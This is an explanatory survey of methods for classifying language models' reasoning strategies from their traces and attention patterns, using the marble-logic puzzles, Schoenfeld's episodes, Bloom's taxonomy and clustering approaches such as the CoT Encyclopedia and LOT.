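# Classifying the reasoning strategies of language models from attention patterns and reasoning traces

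## What is classified, and what attention and traces record

Language models often write out their working before they answer a question. Researchers call this text a reasoning trace or a chain of thought. Some researchers sort traces by the solution method they seem to show. Others sort solutions by measuring attention, the mechanism through which a model draws on earlier words while it computes the next one. It is still unclear whether the labels from either approach correspond to procedures that a model follows, or only to styles of text, kinds of task and lengths of output.

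A small puzzle shows what such a label should capture. Mondorf and Plank (2024), in *Comparing Inferential Strategies of Humans and Large Language Models in Deductive Reasoning*, took it over from an experiment with human reasoners. It has three premises about the marbles in a box:

- There is a blue marble if and only if there is a white marble.
- There is either a white marble or a red marble, but not both.
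- There is a red marble if and only if there is a pink marble.

Does it follow that if there is a blue marble, there is a pink one?

A solver using supposition following begins by assuming a blue marble. It infers that there is a white one, so there is no red one, so there is no pink one, and it answers no. Its trace consists of bare statements about single marbles. A solver using chain construction assumes nothing and turns the premises into conditionals: if blue then white, if white then not red, if not red then not pink. Each conditional starts where the last one ended, and together they give "if blue then not pink", so the answer is again no.

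The two solutions use the same premises in the same order and pass through the same colours. Their text differs by little more than the word "if", so a classifier that tells them apart may be detecting either the procedure or just that word.

One model can use both strategies on the same problem and make the same mistake with each. Mondorf and Plank print two responses by LLaMA-2-Chat-70B, an open model from Meta, from runs that differ only in the random seed. The problem states that a box holds a pink marble if and only if it holds an olive one, that it holds a brown marble if it holds an olive one, and that it holds either a brown marble or a black one but not both. The proposed conclusion is that the box holds either a pink marble or a black one, but not both. One response starts by supposing a pink marble and the other links conditionals, but both answer "True" after checking a single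 case. Mondorf and Plank call both answers partially correct, but the conclusion does not follow, because a box with only a brown marble satisfies every premise and contains neither a pink marble nor a black one.

### Strategies, step types and reasoning states

A strategy, in the strict sense, is a procedure for solving a whole problem when another procedure could reach the same answer. *Uncovering Latent Reasoning Strategies in Language Models* (2026) uses the word this way. According to the paper, a model's responses to a question are a mixture over several strategies, and the model has no separate variable that identifies the one in use, so researchers have to infer it.

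A step type is the function of one sentence or step in a trace, such as planning, computing or verifying. Mondorf and Plank print a LLaMA-2-70B trace with comments in which their annotators label both step types and a strategy. The annotators first mark "reformulation" of statements 1, 2 and 3 and then a repetition of the conclusion, which are step types. Their next comment, "chain construction", is a strategy and covers several sentences. A scheme with only step types could hardly distinguish the two marble solutions, since both consist of the same three deductions, unless it had a label for making an assumption.

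*Cognitive Mirrors* (2025) links attention heads, the components that carry out attention, to human cognitive functions involved in reasoning. These functions are closer to step types than to strategies, because each is something a single step does and almost any strategy can use it.

A reasoning state is the mode a generation is in at a given moment, such as useful reflection or looping. *When Reasoning Goes Astray* (2026) trains a classifier, RADAR, that uses attention to estimate which of four such states an unfinished trace is in. A state can change while the strategy stays the same. For example, either marble solution could start looping halfway through without switching to a different strategy.

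Much of the work described as strategy classification labels step types or states. These labels can be useful, for instance for stopping a model that is stuck in a loop. But a measure that distinguishes a loop from progress may not distinguish assuming a blue marble from chaining conditionals, and testing whether it does requires a problem that can be solved either way.

### How a transformer writes a trace

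A transformer, the type of network behind these models, generates text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. It turns every token so far into a vector, passes the vectors through a stack of layers, and computes a probability for each possible next token. A sampling procedure draws one token according to those probabilities and appends it to the text, and the computation runs again on the longer text. Because the draw is random, the same prompt can lead to different strategies under different random seeds. Each new token becomes input for everything after it, so the phrase "suppose there is a blue marble" changes what the network computes next, regardless of what caused the phrase.

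Attention heads move information between positions in the text. *Attention Mechanisms in Neural Networks* (2026) gives the standard formula:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

The head computes three vectors for every position. The query encodes what kind of information is relevant there, the key encodes what kind of information the position holds, and the value is the content the head can copy from it. Q, K and V are these vectors stacked into matrices, one row per position. QKᵀ contains the dot product of each query with each key, which is large when the two match. Dividing by √d, where d is the number of entries in a key vector, keeps the scores from growing with d. Otherwise the gradients would almost vanish, which would make training harder. Softmax then exponentiates each score and divides it by the sum over its row, so that the entries in a row are positive and add up to 1.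 In a model that writes from left to right, a mask removes all later positions before softmax is applied.

The softmax outputs are the attention weights. If three earlier positions have scaled scores of 2, 1 and 0, their weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The head's attention pattern is the full table of weights, with a row for each token and a column for each position it can draw on. For a text of 1,000 tokens, the table holds about half a million weights, and a model has many heads in each of its many layers. Researchers therefore nearly always reduce the table to a few summary numbers or view it as an image.

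Some attention maps have recognisable shapes. *Attention Illuminates LLM Reasoning* (2025) shows a sawtooth close to the diagonal for heads that attend to the immediately preceding tokens, and vertical stripes for heads that attend to the same few distant tokens from many positions. *Improving Chain-of-Thought for Logical Reasoning via Attention-Aware Intervention* (2026) describes "anchor" heads in the open model Qwen3-8B, where almost all of a token's attention weight falls on the token itself, so only the diagonal is bright.

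A head does more than compute weights. The last step of the formula multiplies them by V, and another matrix maps the result to the head output, the vector that the head adds to the model's internal state. In the example with three weights, if the value vector has length 0.1 at the first position and length 5 at the second, the first position contributes a vector of length 0.07 and the second contributes one of length 1.2. An attention map would still show the first position as the most important, because it has the largest weight.

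### What a label needs behind it

Faithfulness is the degree to which a trace reflects the computation that produced the answer. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a label from a model's internal activations, the numbers the network computes on the way to its output. Ablation removes or zeroes a component to see how the model's behaviour changes. Activation patching replaces an activation in one run with the activation from another run to test its causal effect. Steering adds a vector to a model's activations to make some behaviour more or less likely.

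With these tools one can spell out what has to hold before "this model used supposition following" is more than a remark about prose:

1. Annotators who read the trace independently give it the same label.
2. The trace reflects the computation that led to the answer.
3. Some internal measure, such as a feature of the attention pattern, tracks the label, and still does so when task, wording and length stay the same.
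4. Changing the mechanism behind that measure changes the behaviour in the way the label predicts.
5. The label recurs across repeated runs, reworded problems and other problems of the same form.

Mondorf and Plank had two annotators independently label 300 responses and report an overall Cohen's kappa of 0.98, where kappa is agreement corrected for chance and 1 is perfect. This is very good evidence that people can identify the strategies from the text, but it is not evidence about the computation, because two readers can agree perfectly about a text that had little to do with how the model got its answer. A probe can also predict a strategy label just by detecting a word that accompanies it, such as "if". Ablations can fail to distinguish strategies too. For example, if a puzzle involves coloured marbles, zeroing an attention head that carries the colours disrupts both ways of solving it,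 which shows only that the model needs the colours. Better evidence would be an intervention that disrupts one way of solving the puzzle and leaves the other intact, or that turns one into the other.

For a classification to recur, each strategy should appear about as often on a given kind of problem when new samples are drawn and new annotators label them. A switch in strategy between seeds doesn't by itself show that the label is unstable, because the definition of a strategy allows a model to have two procedures available.

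### Thinking aloud

Psychologists have argued for decades about whether people can accurately report their own reasoning, a question that also applies to models. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) is the classic case against self-report. It cites an experiment that Norman Maier published in 1931, in which subjects had to tie together two cords that hung from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other. When a subject got stuck, Maier walked past and casually set one cord swinging. Typically within 45 seconds, the subject tied a weight to a cord and made a pendulum. Asked where the idea had come from, subjects gave answers like "It just dawned on me", and fewer than a third mentioned the hint, even under persistent questioning. Some subjects had first seen a useless cue, a weight twirling on a cord. All of them credited the useless cue and denied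 that the swinging cord had played any role.

Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their own behaviour by applying general theories about plausible causes, in which case even a correct explanation can be a lucky guess.

Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, replied that much depends on what people are asked and when. People who think aloud during a task put into words what is in their short-term memory. People who have to explain themselves afterwards may never have attended to the information the question calls for, in which case they infer an answer instead of remembering one. Ericsson and Simon treated every verbal report as data, like a reaction time or an eye movement, rather than as a direct view of the process, and held that the researcher needs a theory of how the subject produced it.

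One of their points, about how experimenters ask questions, bears directly on strategy labels. If an experimenter asks "Did you use X as a subgoal?" and the subject says yes, the answer is weak evidence, because the subject could give it without remembering the solution. If the subject says unprompted, during the task, that they are trying to get X, the evidence is much stronger. General questions such as "How did you do these tasks?" give the weakest evidence, since people can answer them from common knowledge of how one ought to proceed. By the same reasoning, asking a model to name its strategy is a poor substitute for coding the steps it wrote.

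A reasoning trace differs from human thinking aloud in how it affects the reasoning. Ericsson and Simon predicted that thinking aloud would slow people down a little but not change the course of their thought. A language model takes every token it writes as input to what follows, so the trace has some causal role in the answer. The trace may still be an inaccurate account of the computation, since a sentence can influence the next one while misdescribing the step that produced it.

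Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, noted that Nisbett and Wilson's article was perhaps the most cited in the recent history of consciousness studies, but that no empirical programme was continuing its work. Think-aloud studies also declined, because transcribing and coding them was laborious. Language models have now reduced that labour. Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up the think-aloud method*, automated both tasks in a study of 640 people who thought aloud while solving the Game of 24, an arithmetic puzzle. *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (2025) compares 1,346 human think-aloud transcripts with traces from 15 models on the same 30 problems. *Reasoning-Trace Analysis Using Large Language Models for Interpretable Q-Matrix Construction* (2026) applies the cautious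 version of the method to models, checking the steps of a trace against external criteria instead of taking them as a transparent record.

### Which models researchers can examine

Classifying a model's reasoning from its trace requires access to the trace, which outsiders mostly lack for the best-known commercial models. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide for developers, no setting returns the raw chain of thought of its Claude models. Developers can get a summary written by a different model, but the newer models return no thinking text unless developers request it. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide that covers GPT-5.5, and Google's *Gemini thinking* also describe summaries offered in place of the raw tokens. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did return its full thinking, but the Claude 4 models return summaries, according to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions*. OpenAI's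 open-weight gpt-oss models expose the raw text, and OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how developers can pass it on.

Classifying a summary of a reasoning trace means labelling text that another model wrote. A summariser that condenses "suppose there is a blue marble, then there is a white one" into "if blue then white" makes supposition following look like chain construction. An outsider can still learn how long a trace was without reading it, because OpenAI reports the number of hidden reasoning tokens and Anthropic bills for the full count.

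Access to a proprietary model's internals is more restricted than access to its reasoning traces. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) had no access to full activations for the proprietary models in its sample, so it instead checked whether the right option appeared in the first five tokens of output. Attention weights are also unavailable for proprietary models, so outside researchers who study attention patterns use models with public weights.

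## Defining strategy types from theories of human reasoning

Researchers need a set of categories to classify a readable reasoning trace. Many take theirs from psychology or education, where researchers coded transcripts of human problem solving long before language models existed. They turn a theory into a codebook, which lists the labels and specifies how much text gets one label and how annotators should choose when two labels seem to fit.

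The unit of analysis, which is the amount of text that receives one label, largely determines what kind of label is possible. No single sentence can be labeled "supposition following", because that strategy lies in how each sentence builds on the one before. An annotator who labels one sentence at a time therefore identifies types of steps, and someone still has to infer the strategy from their sequence.

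A theory should also predict more than the strategy label. If people solve some puzzles by making a supposition and working out what follows, a theory of that procedure should predict which puzzles they use it on, which mistakes it leads to and what form their conclusions take. No experiment could falsify a list of categories that makes no such predictions, though the list may still be convenient.

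### Five strategies for the marble problems

The marble puzzles come from *Strategies in sentential reasoning* (Van der Henst, Yang and Johnson-Laird, 2002), which lists five strategies based on four experiments. Sentential reasoning is reasoning with words such as "if", "or" and "not". An earlier conference paper, *Strategies and Tactics in Sentential Reasoning* (Yang, van der Henst and Johnson-Laird, 2000), also presented the theory.

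In the first experiment of the conference paper, eight Princeton undergraduates with no training in logic solved twelve problems while thinking aloud. They could use pencil and paper, and a camera above them recorded what they wrote. Nobody gave a wrong answer, though some were right for the wrong reasons. The researchers could fit every solution into their list. The percentages are shares of all strategy uses:

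- **Incremental diagram (34%).** The solver draws one diagram of all the possibilities that the premises allow. For the puzzle about blue, white, red and pink marbles, it would have two lines, "blue white" and "red pink". No line contains both blue and pink, so the conclusion fails.
- **Chain construction (25%).** The solver links conditionals end to end.
- **Supposition following (21%).** The solver assumes a marble, or starts from a plain fact in the premises, and traces the consequences.
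- **Compound strategy (19%).** The solver merges two premises into a new statement, such as "if blue then not red", and then merges that with the next premise.
- **Concatenation (0%).** The solver strings the premises into one long statement and reads the conclusion off it. Nobody did this in the first experiment, but people concatenated premises in later ones.

Six of the eight students used more than one strategy, so a strategy is not a fixed trait of a person.

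According to the theory behind the list, people reason with mental models, each of which represents one possibility. "Either black or gray, but not both" gives two models, and supposing that there is no black marble eliminates one and leaves gray. People have a stock of small tactics like this one, which they assemble into strategies as they work.

Several possibilities are harder to keep in mind than one, so the theory predicts that people make more errors and use diagrams more often on problems with more models. Yang and colleagues tested this on 20 students with 36 problems. As the number of models rose from one to two to three, errors rose from 8% to 15% to 20% and the use of diagrams rose from 21% to 26% to 49%, while the use of supposition following fell from 69% to 45%.

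The theory also predicts that people who look at a diagram of separate possibilities will tend to answer with a list of alternatives joined by "or". In an experiment where 24 students had to come up with their own conclusions, those who mainly used diagrams gave such an answer on 63% of the problems they solved with diagrams. Students who mainly used other strategies did so on 11% of the problems they solved without diagrams.

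In their last experiment, twenty students solved four problems stated with "or" and four logically equivalent ones stated with "if". They used diagrams on 56% of the "or" problems and 23% of the "if" problems. Order also mattered. Students who began with the "if" problems used diagrams on only 10% of them, compared with 35% for students who had already done the "or" problems. This is a problem for anyone training a classifier, because even in people, a classifier could guess the strategy better than chance from the wording of the question alone.

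Yang and colleagues also said their theory would have been refuted if difficulty had not grown with the number of mental models, or if everyone had used one fixed strategy, as in a rival theory by the psychologist Lance Rips in which people apply formal rules of inference. But they noted that supposition following resembles the procedure Rips proposed. A transcript with that label therefore fits either theory, and only the further predictions can separate the two. Yang and colleagues also conceded that the transcripts did not reveal the mechanisms behind the tactics.

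### The same problems given to language models

Mondorf and Plank gave the twelve problems from the first of the 2002 experiments to five open models: Llama 2 in three sizes, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B. They told each model to think aloud and gave it no worked examples, because these might have biased it toward one strategy. Each model answered every problem with five random seeds, producing 60 responses. The two annotators recorded the strategy in each response, whether the reasoning was logically sound, and whether the final answer was correct.

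In the results below, the strategy columns give each strategy's percentage of all strategy uses, averaged over seeds. The last two columns give percentages of responses.

| | Supposition | Chain | Compound | Concatenation | Symbolic | Correct answer | Sound reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 55.1 | 17.3 | 8.9 | 1.4 | 17.3 | 45.0 | 25.0 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 38.4 | 10.7 | 38.4 | 3.4 | 9.1 | 55.0 | 25.0 |
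| LLaMA-2-7B | 50.2 | 30.2 | 10.9 | 5.4 | 3.3 | 46.7 | 0.0 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 35.7 | 46.9 | 8.7 | 8.7 | 0.0 | 40.0 | 15.0 |
| LLaMA-2-70B | 42.3 | 46.8 | 2.9 | 1.8 | 6.2 | 56.7 | 31.7 |
| People | 21 | 25 | 19 | 0 | 0 | 100 | not reported |

The row for people leaves out their most common strategy, the incremental diagram, because no model used it. Mondorf and Plank suspect that pencil and paper encouraged people to draw. They also added a category, the symbolic strategy, because models sometimes translated the premises into logical notation or built a truth table, which nobody in the human study had done.

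These two differences may be related. A truth table lists possibilities and marks which ones the premises allow. An incremental diagram is similar but leaves out the impossible cases. If the codebook had counted truth tables as diagrams, some of the models' responses would have qualified, so the count of zero depends on that choice. The change would be small if most of the symbolic responses were translations into notation rather than truth tables, which wouldn't surprise me.

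All five models answered at about chance level, which is 50% for yes-or-no questions. At most 31.7% of a model's responses were soundly reasoned, and sound reasoning correlated only moderately with correct answers (r = 0.45). Models often reached the right answer through flawed steps, and sometimes reasoned soundly but gave the wrong answer. LLaMA-2-7B got 46.7% of its answers right without giving a single sound argument. Its strategy counts add up to only 52% of its responses, so the annotators found no strategy in about half or more of them.

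The soundness of the reasoning varied with the strategy, but differently in each model. Mistral-7B-Instruct tended to reason correctly with chains and compound statements and to make errors when it followed suppositions, whereas LLaMA-2-70B was good at following suppositions and struggled with symbols. Some errors resembled human ones. Proving "either A or B, but not both" takes two chains, but the models often relied on one, as Yang and colleagues had found people usually do.

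Zephyr-7B and Mistral-7B-Instruct are both fine-tuned from Mistral-7B, but in different ways. Zephyr used the compound strategy far less than Mistral-7B-Instruct (8.9% against 38.4%) and followed suppositions far more, yet both reasoned soundly in 25% of responses. Fine-tuning may have changed how the model phrases its reasoning without much changing its ability to reason. Or it may have changed the reasoning procedure to one that worked no better. The labels are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

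The study also could not test the theory's main prediction. Every problem in Yang and colleagues' first experiment required exactly two mental models, and the matching human percentages indicate that Mondorf and Plank reused this problem set. Because the number of models was constant, their data cannot show whether a language model changes strategy as the number of possibilities increases. They list problem complexity and the effect of connectives among the questions they left open. They applied the theory's categories to language models without repeating the experiments that had supported the theory.

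The numerical results are now out of date. Llama 2 and its contemporaries came before models trained to write long reasoning traces, so their chance-level accuracy on three-premise puzzles is not evidence of how current systems perform. The codebook remains more useful because its labels still apply to whole procedures that are alternative ways to solve the same problem.

### Schoenfeld's episodes

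For the long mathematical traces of newer models, researchers have used a theory that the education researcher Alan Schoenfeld published in 1985. He studied hundreds of hours of video of people thinking aloud while working on unfamiliar mathematics problems, and divided their work into episodes. His central claim was that good problem solvers differ from others more in how they manage their knowledge, for example by noticing that an approach is failing, than in how much mathematics they know.

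Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Thinking Process of Reasoning Models*, first applied the theory to DeepSeek-R1, an open model that prints its full trace. Their seven categories for sentences are:

- Read: repeating the question.
- Analyze: recalling theory, deducing relationships or introducing symbols.
- Plan: announcing the next step.
- Implement: carrying out the plan.
- Explore: guessing or generating possible ideas.
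- Verify: judging whether something is correct.
- Monitor: hesitating or moving between episodes, as in "But wait, hold on."

Two of the researchers tried a draft guidebook on five responses each and revised the definitions that caused trouble. Three trained annotators then completed the set of 38 responses to SAT mathematics questions, which contained 3,087 sentences. A recurring difficulty was that a sentence can belong to two episodes at once, as when a model plans how to verify something. Li, Zhang and colleagues therefore also labeled each paragraph as General, Explore or Verify, so that a Plan sentence could appear in a Verify paragraph.

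Much of the scheme is in these rules, not in the category names. GPT-4.1 matched the human labels on 44% of paragraphs with a simple prompt and 74% with the guidebook. The paper also reports that transitions between episodes, such as Plan followed by Implement, align strongly with human behaviour, but its transition matrix comes from DeepSeek-R1 alone. To support the claim, someone would have to code human transcripts with the same guidebook and compare their transition matrix with the model's.

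Li, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models*, scaled up this approach and called it ThinkARM. They collected 410,991 sentences from 15 models working on 100 olympiad-level problems. They checked GPT-5's labelling against 7,067 human-labelled sentences, then used it to label the full set. They added an eighth category, Answer. They also dropped the paragraph labels to keep the units uniform, which made models easier to compare but lost the distinction between planning a solution and planning a check.

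Across the reasoning models, the episodes followed a regular order. Reading fell off quickly, while analysis and planning declined more gradually. Implementation peaked in the middle of the trace, and verification rose steadily toward the end. Monitoring was most common at the beginning and end. This pattern is reproducible but fairly easy for a theory to explain, since a solver can hardly check a result before having one.

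The difference between reasoning models and other models is clearest in Qwen-3-32B, which can run with its reasoning mode on or off. With the mode on, it wrote about 12,900 tokens per problem, of which 37% were Implement, 12% Explore and 11% Verify. With the mode off, it wrote about 2,600 tokens, of which 66% were Implement, 1% Explore and 3% Verify. Reasoning traces also contained more loops in which a model explored, paused to monitor its progress and explored again.

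Such profiles depend partly on which text the researcher can see. Proprietary reasoning models with hidden traces, such as o1-mini, looked much like ordinary models because only their final answers were available. The profiles also depend on the kind of problem. On 50 grade-school problems, Qwen-3-32B in reasoning mode spent 56% of its tokens on verification, five times the share on the olympiad problems.

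Length is harder to rule out. Li, Fan and colleagues compared a small distilled model with three versions that other researchers had trained to reason more briefly, and they concluded that these methods suppress different behaviours. But the share of verification falls in step with length:

| Version | Tokens per problem | Verify |
|---|---|---|
| Original (R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B) | 9,897 | 11.4% |
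| Arora and Zanette's method | 5,312 | 9.9% |
| ThinkPrune | 4,054 | 8.4% |
| L1 | 2,437 | 7.0% |

Four models are too few to determine what causes the difference, and attributing it to the training method would first require comparing traces of equal length.

The distinct vocabularies of ThinkARM's categories raise a similar problem. Words like "maybe" and "suspect" are typical of Explore, and "confusing" and "messy" are typical of Monitor. Li, Fan and colleagues take this as a sign that the categories capture meaningful differences in behaviour. However, the guidebook defines exploring partly as guessing, and people mark guesses with words like "maybe", so an annotator who labelled text by such words alone would also produce distinct vocabularies.

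ThinkARM comes closest to testing Schoenfeld's own claim. It analyzed 500 traces from five open models and used a regression on the episodes and the transitions between them to predict whether the answer was correct. Moving from exploration to monitoring or to renewed analysis was associated with correct answers, while a large share of exploration was associated with wrong ones. This is roughly what one would expect if managing one's knowledge matters as much as Schoenfeld thought. But harder problems could produce the same pattern, because they call for more exploration and lead to more wrong answers.

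These labels all describe types of steps, and most sentences in either marble solution would be labeled Analyze. A distinctive sequence of episodes might still identify a strategy, but researchers would have to show this on problems where they know the solver's strategy.

### Other schemes, other boundaries

*Cognitive Profiling of LRMs' Reasoning Traces Using Bloom's Taxonomy* (Zoumpoulidi, Paraskevopoulos and Potamianos, 2026) uses a scale from education that ranks six kinds of thinking by complexity: remembering, understanding, applying, analyzing, evaluating and creating. An open model, Llama-3.3-70B, divides each trace into segments of any length that each perform one cognitive operation, then labels them. The written rules are unusually explicit. For example, a phrase like "Let me" belongs to the operation it introduces, and a segment that evaluates a result counts as evaluating even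 if it involves some calculation, because the higher level takes precedence.

This scheme and Schoenfeld's can put the same sentence in different categories. Repeating a question word for word is Remembering in this scheme and paraphrasing it is Understanding, while Schoenfeld's scheme labels both as Read. Recalling a theorem is also Remembering, but Schoenfeld's scheme labels it as Analyze. Both choices are reasonable because Schoenfeld's scheme classifies sentences by stage of problem solving and this one by kind of thinking. Readers therefore need the codebook to interpret a finding that a model "analyzes" 30% of the time.

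Zoumpoulidi and colleagues found that the traces of seven models on mathematics problems tend to move from remembering and understanding to applying and then evaluating. They describe this order as mirroring Bloom's hierarchy, but the match is imperfect because analyzing ranks above applying yet peaks before it. The hierarchy also gives little reason to expect such an order, since it ranks types of thinking by complexity, not by when a solver should use them.

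A behavior can meet the definition of a strategy label without being well described by it. Phi-4-reasoning had by far the largest share of Remembering, 28.4%, with a surge at the end of its traces. When the researchers read some of these traces, they found the model repeatedly restating its intended answer and the format it would use. The codebook counts restating information as Remembering, but this behavior is better described as being stuck on the final answer, which is a reasoning state rather than a strategy.

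Zoumpoulidi and colleagues also tested whether Bloom levels and the transitions between them help predict correct answers beyond what token count alone predicts, a check that more studies in this literature could use. The AUC, which is the probability that the predictor ranks a random correct trace above a random incorrect one, was 0.613 with token count alone and 0.676 with the full set of 43 features. The predictor's accuracy rose only from 62.3% to 63.1%. The categories therefore carry some information beyond length, but not much.

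In *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) divide reasoning more finely, into 17 categories under five headings: analysis, inference, judgment, suggestion and reflection. They drew on logic, education and cognitive psychology. They labelled reasoning by paragraph, and a paragraph could have several labels, although 82% got just one. Human annotators labelled 9,841 of the 277,534 steps in the mathematics corpus, and an automated annotator labelled the rest, with weaker agreement on rare categories.

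Finer categories preserve distinctions that are lost in broad ones. Generating a hypothesis and recalling an analogy both count as suggestions, and both were more common in failed traces, but the suggestion category as a whole did not differ significantly between success and failure. Models also often reflected on an answer after reaching it, but these checks mostly repeated earlier reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 corrected only five wrong answers this way, all by fixing the format. A scheme with a single Verify label would not distinguish such a check from one that identified the source of an error.

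Chen and colleagues then took 62 cases where a model had failed to correct itself, cut the trace after the wrong answer and prompted the model to look for causes, consider alternatives and adjust its approach. It corrected 43. This suggests that richer reflection helps, but the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of any one category. A less specific request to try again might also have corrected some of the answers.

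Several of the 17 labels use "strategy" or a similar term in their definitions. Strategic planning marks a sentence that proposes an approach, and branch changing marks a switch to another one, but neither label specifies the approach. For example, branch changing would cover both a switch from making a supposition to building a chain and the reverse.

*Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* mixes several levels of description in one taxonomy. It includes properties of valid reasoning, such as logical coherence; forms of self-management, such as choosing a strategy; ways of organising information, such as hierarchies; and operations, such as backtracking and forward chaining. Forward chaining, which works from the given facts toward the goal, is the closest of these to a strategy, since a solver could often work backward from the goal instead. Coherence, by contrast,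 is a quality that any strategy can have or lack. The paper also examines how the elements connect over the course of a trace, which could in principle reveal whole procedures that counting the elements would miss.

Its comparison of models with people is evidence about whether the labels mean the same thing in both. The cognitive elements predicted correct answers better in humans than in models. If an element such as self-monitoring worked the same way in both, we would expect its presence to predict correct answers about equally well. The gap could mean that models write the words without carrying out the process they describe, or that the element helps models in some other way.

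### What a human theory can predict about a transformer

Theories of human reasoning rely on facts about human cognition. For example, the mental-model account predicts more errors on problems with more possibilities because human working memory is limited. A transformer can draw on every premise in its context at each step, so applying this prediction to transformers requires a further assumption about what is hard for them to track.

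Researchers could still easily run the behavioural experiments on a language model by giving it the "if" and "or" versions of the same problem, varying the number of possibilities, and checking whether its strategies shift as people's did. A similar shift would show that the strategy labels at least reflect a pattern that goes beyond the wording of one trace. It would be weaker evidence that the model reasons with mental models, because a network trained on human writing could learn which style of argument usually follows "if" without representing possibilities as people do.

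The two strategies use earlier lines differently, which leads to a sharper prediction. In supposition following, "there is no red marble" depends on the earlier line that there is a white one. In chain construction, "if white then not red" follows from a single premise, and the previous line matters only for deciding which conditional to write next. If a researcher stops a model from drawing on its own earlier lines while it writes the next one, a supposition follower should lose the basis for its next claim, unless it can work out the whole sequence again from the question. A chain builder should still be able to write a true conditional, although it might not fit the chain. Mondorf and Plank studied only their models' output and left such questions about mechanisms to future work.

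Chen and colleagues use human thought processes as "descriptive templates" for observable behaviour in a trace, and make no claim about mechanisms inside the model. This is reasonable, because a label such as "checks an earlier result" can help someone find wasted computation even if nothing in the network resembles human checking.

But the reply limits what the labels can support. Li, Zhang and colleagues state that coding episodes uncovers a model's "dynamic metacognitive regulation", which is a claim about the process behind the text and does not fit well with treating the labels as descriptions. The reply also removes the main reason to prefer categories from a human theory. As descriptions, they have to be judged on reliability and usefulness against any other set of categories, including those an algorithm finds by clustering the traces.

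## Deriving types from the traces themselves

An annotator with a fixed codebook can only record behaviour that the codebook's writers anticipated, and training can produce behaviour that no theory of human reasoning would suggest. In *Your Thoughts Tell Who You Are*, Chen, Mao and colleagues (2025) found that the open model Phi-4-reasoning-plus spends many steps checking that its answer has the exact format the question requires. They attribute this habit to the training of such models, in which a program extracts the answer from the text before scoring it, so a correct answer in the wrong format earns no reward. Zoumpoulidi and colleagues, using their codebook, counted much the same habit as Remembering in the related model Phi-4-reasoning.

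Several research groups therefore derive their categories from the traces, usually with a clustering algorithm or a second language model. They still have to choose which texts to compare, how many categories to form and how to score the result, and these choices can change which types they find.

### From free descriptions to contrasting rubrics

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *The CoT Encyclopedia*, took traces by three open models on questions in science, general knowledge and mathematics, and turned them into categories in five steps:

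1. GPT-4o reads the traces and proposes criteria for describing them. Each criterion is a pair of opposites, such as top-down and bottom-up analysis. This step produced 4,057 criteria, many of them redundant.
2. An embedding model converts each criterion into a vector, so that criteria with similar meanings get nearby vectors.
3. A clustering algorithm merges nearby criteria. The researchers chose the number of clusters by silhouette score, which is high when items lie close to their own cluster and far from the next one. This gave six clusters, each represented by its most central criterion.
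4. GPT-4o writes a rubric for each of the six criteria, describing both opposites.
5. A language model assigns every trace to one side of each rubric.

The rubrics apply to whole responses, as strategy labels must. The first measure of success is whether people find the results sensible. Four annotators each gave yes-or-no judgements on 25 responses. They approved 51% of the analyses that used an older fixed list of four behaviours (verification, backtracking, subgoal setting and backward chaining), and 92–97% of the new method's outputs, depending on the stage.

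Each response had only one rater, so the study can't show whether raters agree. People may also approve of a description because it is vague. For example, one contrast is between inductive and deductive reasoning, and both marble solutions are deductive. Both could also count as bottom-up, since each works from single premises. The six rubrics might therefore describe both solutions acceptably without distinguishing them.

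Lee, Kim and colleagues also argue that their criteria are better because they separate models more clearly. Differences between the three models were about 0.1 standard deviations on the four older behaviours and up to 0.4 on the new criteria. But differences in the models' writing styles would also produce this larger separation.

They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 100,000 mathematics problems, once with free-form answers and once with the same problems as multiple choice. Changing the format shifted the labels by up to 1.5 standard deviations, whereas changing the subject matter shifted them by less than 0.2. When they blended the weights of the two models in varying proportions, the share of bottom-up responses on one mathematics benchmark fell from nearly 85% at the multiple-choice end to about 15% at the free-form end.

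This is decent evidence that training affects whatever the labels measure, but it is harder to say what that is. The free-form model was also wordier, and on a benchmark of general instructions it wrote "wait" 8.76 times per answer, compared with 1.89 for the multiple-choice model. A real shift from comparing several options to pursuing one path would change the labels, but wordiness alone might change them too.

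The categories also depend on the questions. When the researchers ran the procedure on safety benchmarks, it produced criteria such as preventive versus risk-engaging. Even with the same criteria, similar questions tended to get similar labels (R² = 0.405). This may well be because models choose their strategy to suit the problem, but the same correlation would appear if the labels only reflected the kind of task.

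Finally, the researchers told models which patterns to follow, and accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, rose from 72.7% to 79.1%. They gave these instructions only on questions the model had first got wrong, so the score could rise but not fall. The fairer comparison is with instructions to follow random or unsuitable patterns, which did worse. Even so, we can't tell from a better score whether the model used the strategy it was told to use.

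### Features that identify the author

LOT (LLM-proposed Open Taxonomy), a method from Chen, Mao and colleagues, starts with two traces that different models wrote for the same question. A third model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, describes how the traces differ. The first two models appear only under code names such as "Omelet", because a real name could reveal a model's size or family.

The annotating model then checks other traces for the same features, recording whether each one occurs or how often. Each trace becomes a row of numbers, and a logistic regression learns to predict from these numbers which model wrote the trace. When the prediction is wrong, the annotating model compares the misclassified pair and proposes more features. The loop ends when the feature list hasn't changed for 20 rounds in a row or when the loop reaches a limit on the number of training samples.

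Success therefore means identifying which of two models wrote an unseen trace, where guessing would be right half the time. LOT was right 80–93% of the time, depending on the dataset, when comparing Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-32B, the smallest and largest of six related models. Accuracy fell as the models got closer in size. In these size comparisons, LOT beat a classifier built on the same four fixed behaviours by 11.7% on average, though the two performed similarly on some mathematics comparisons.

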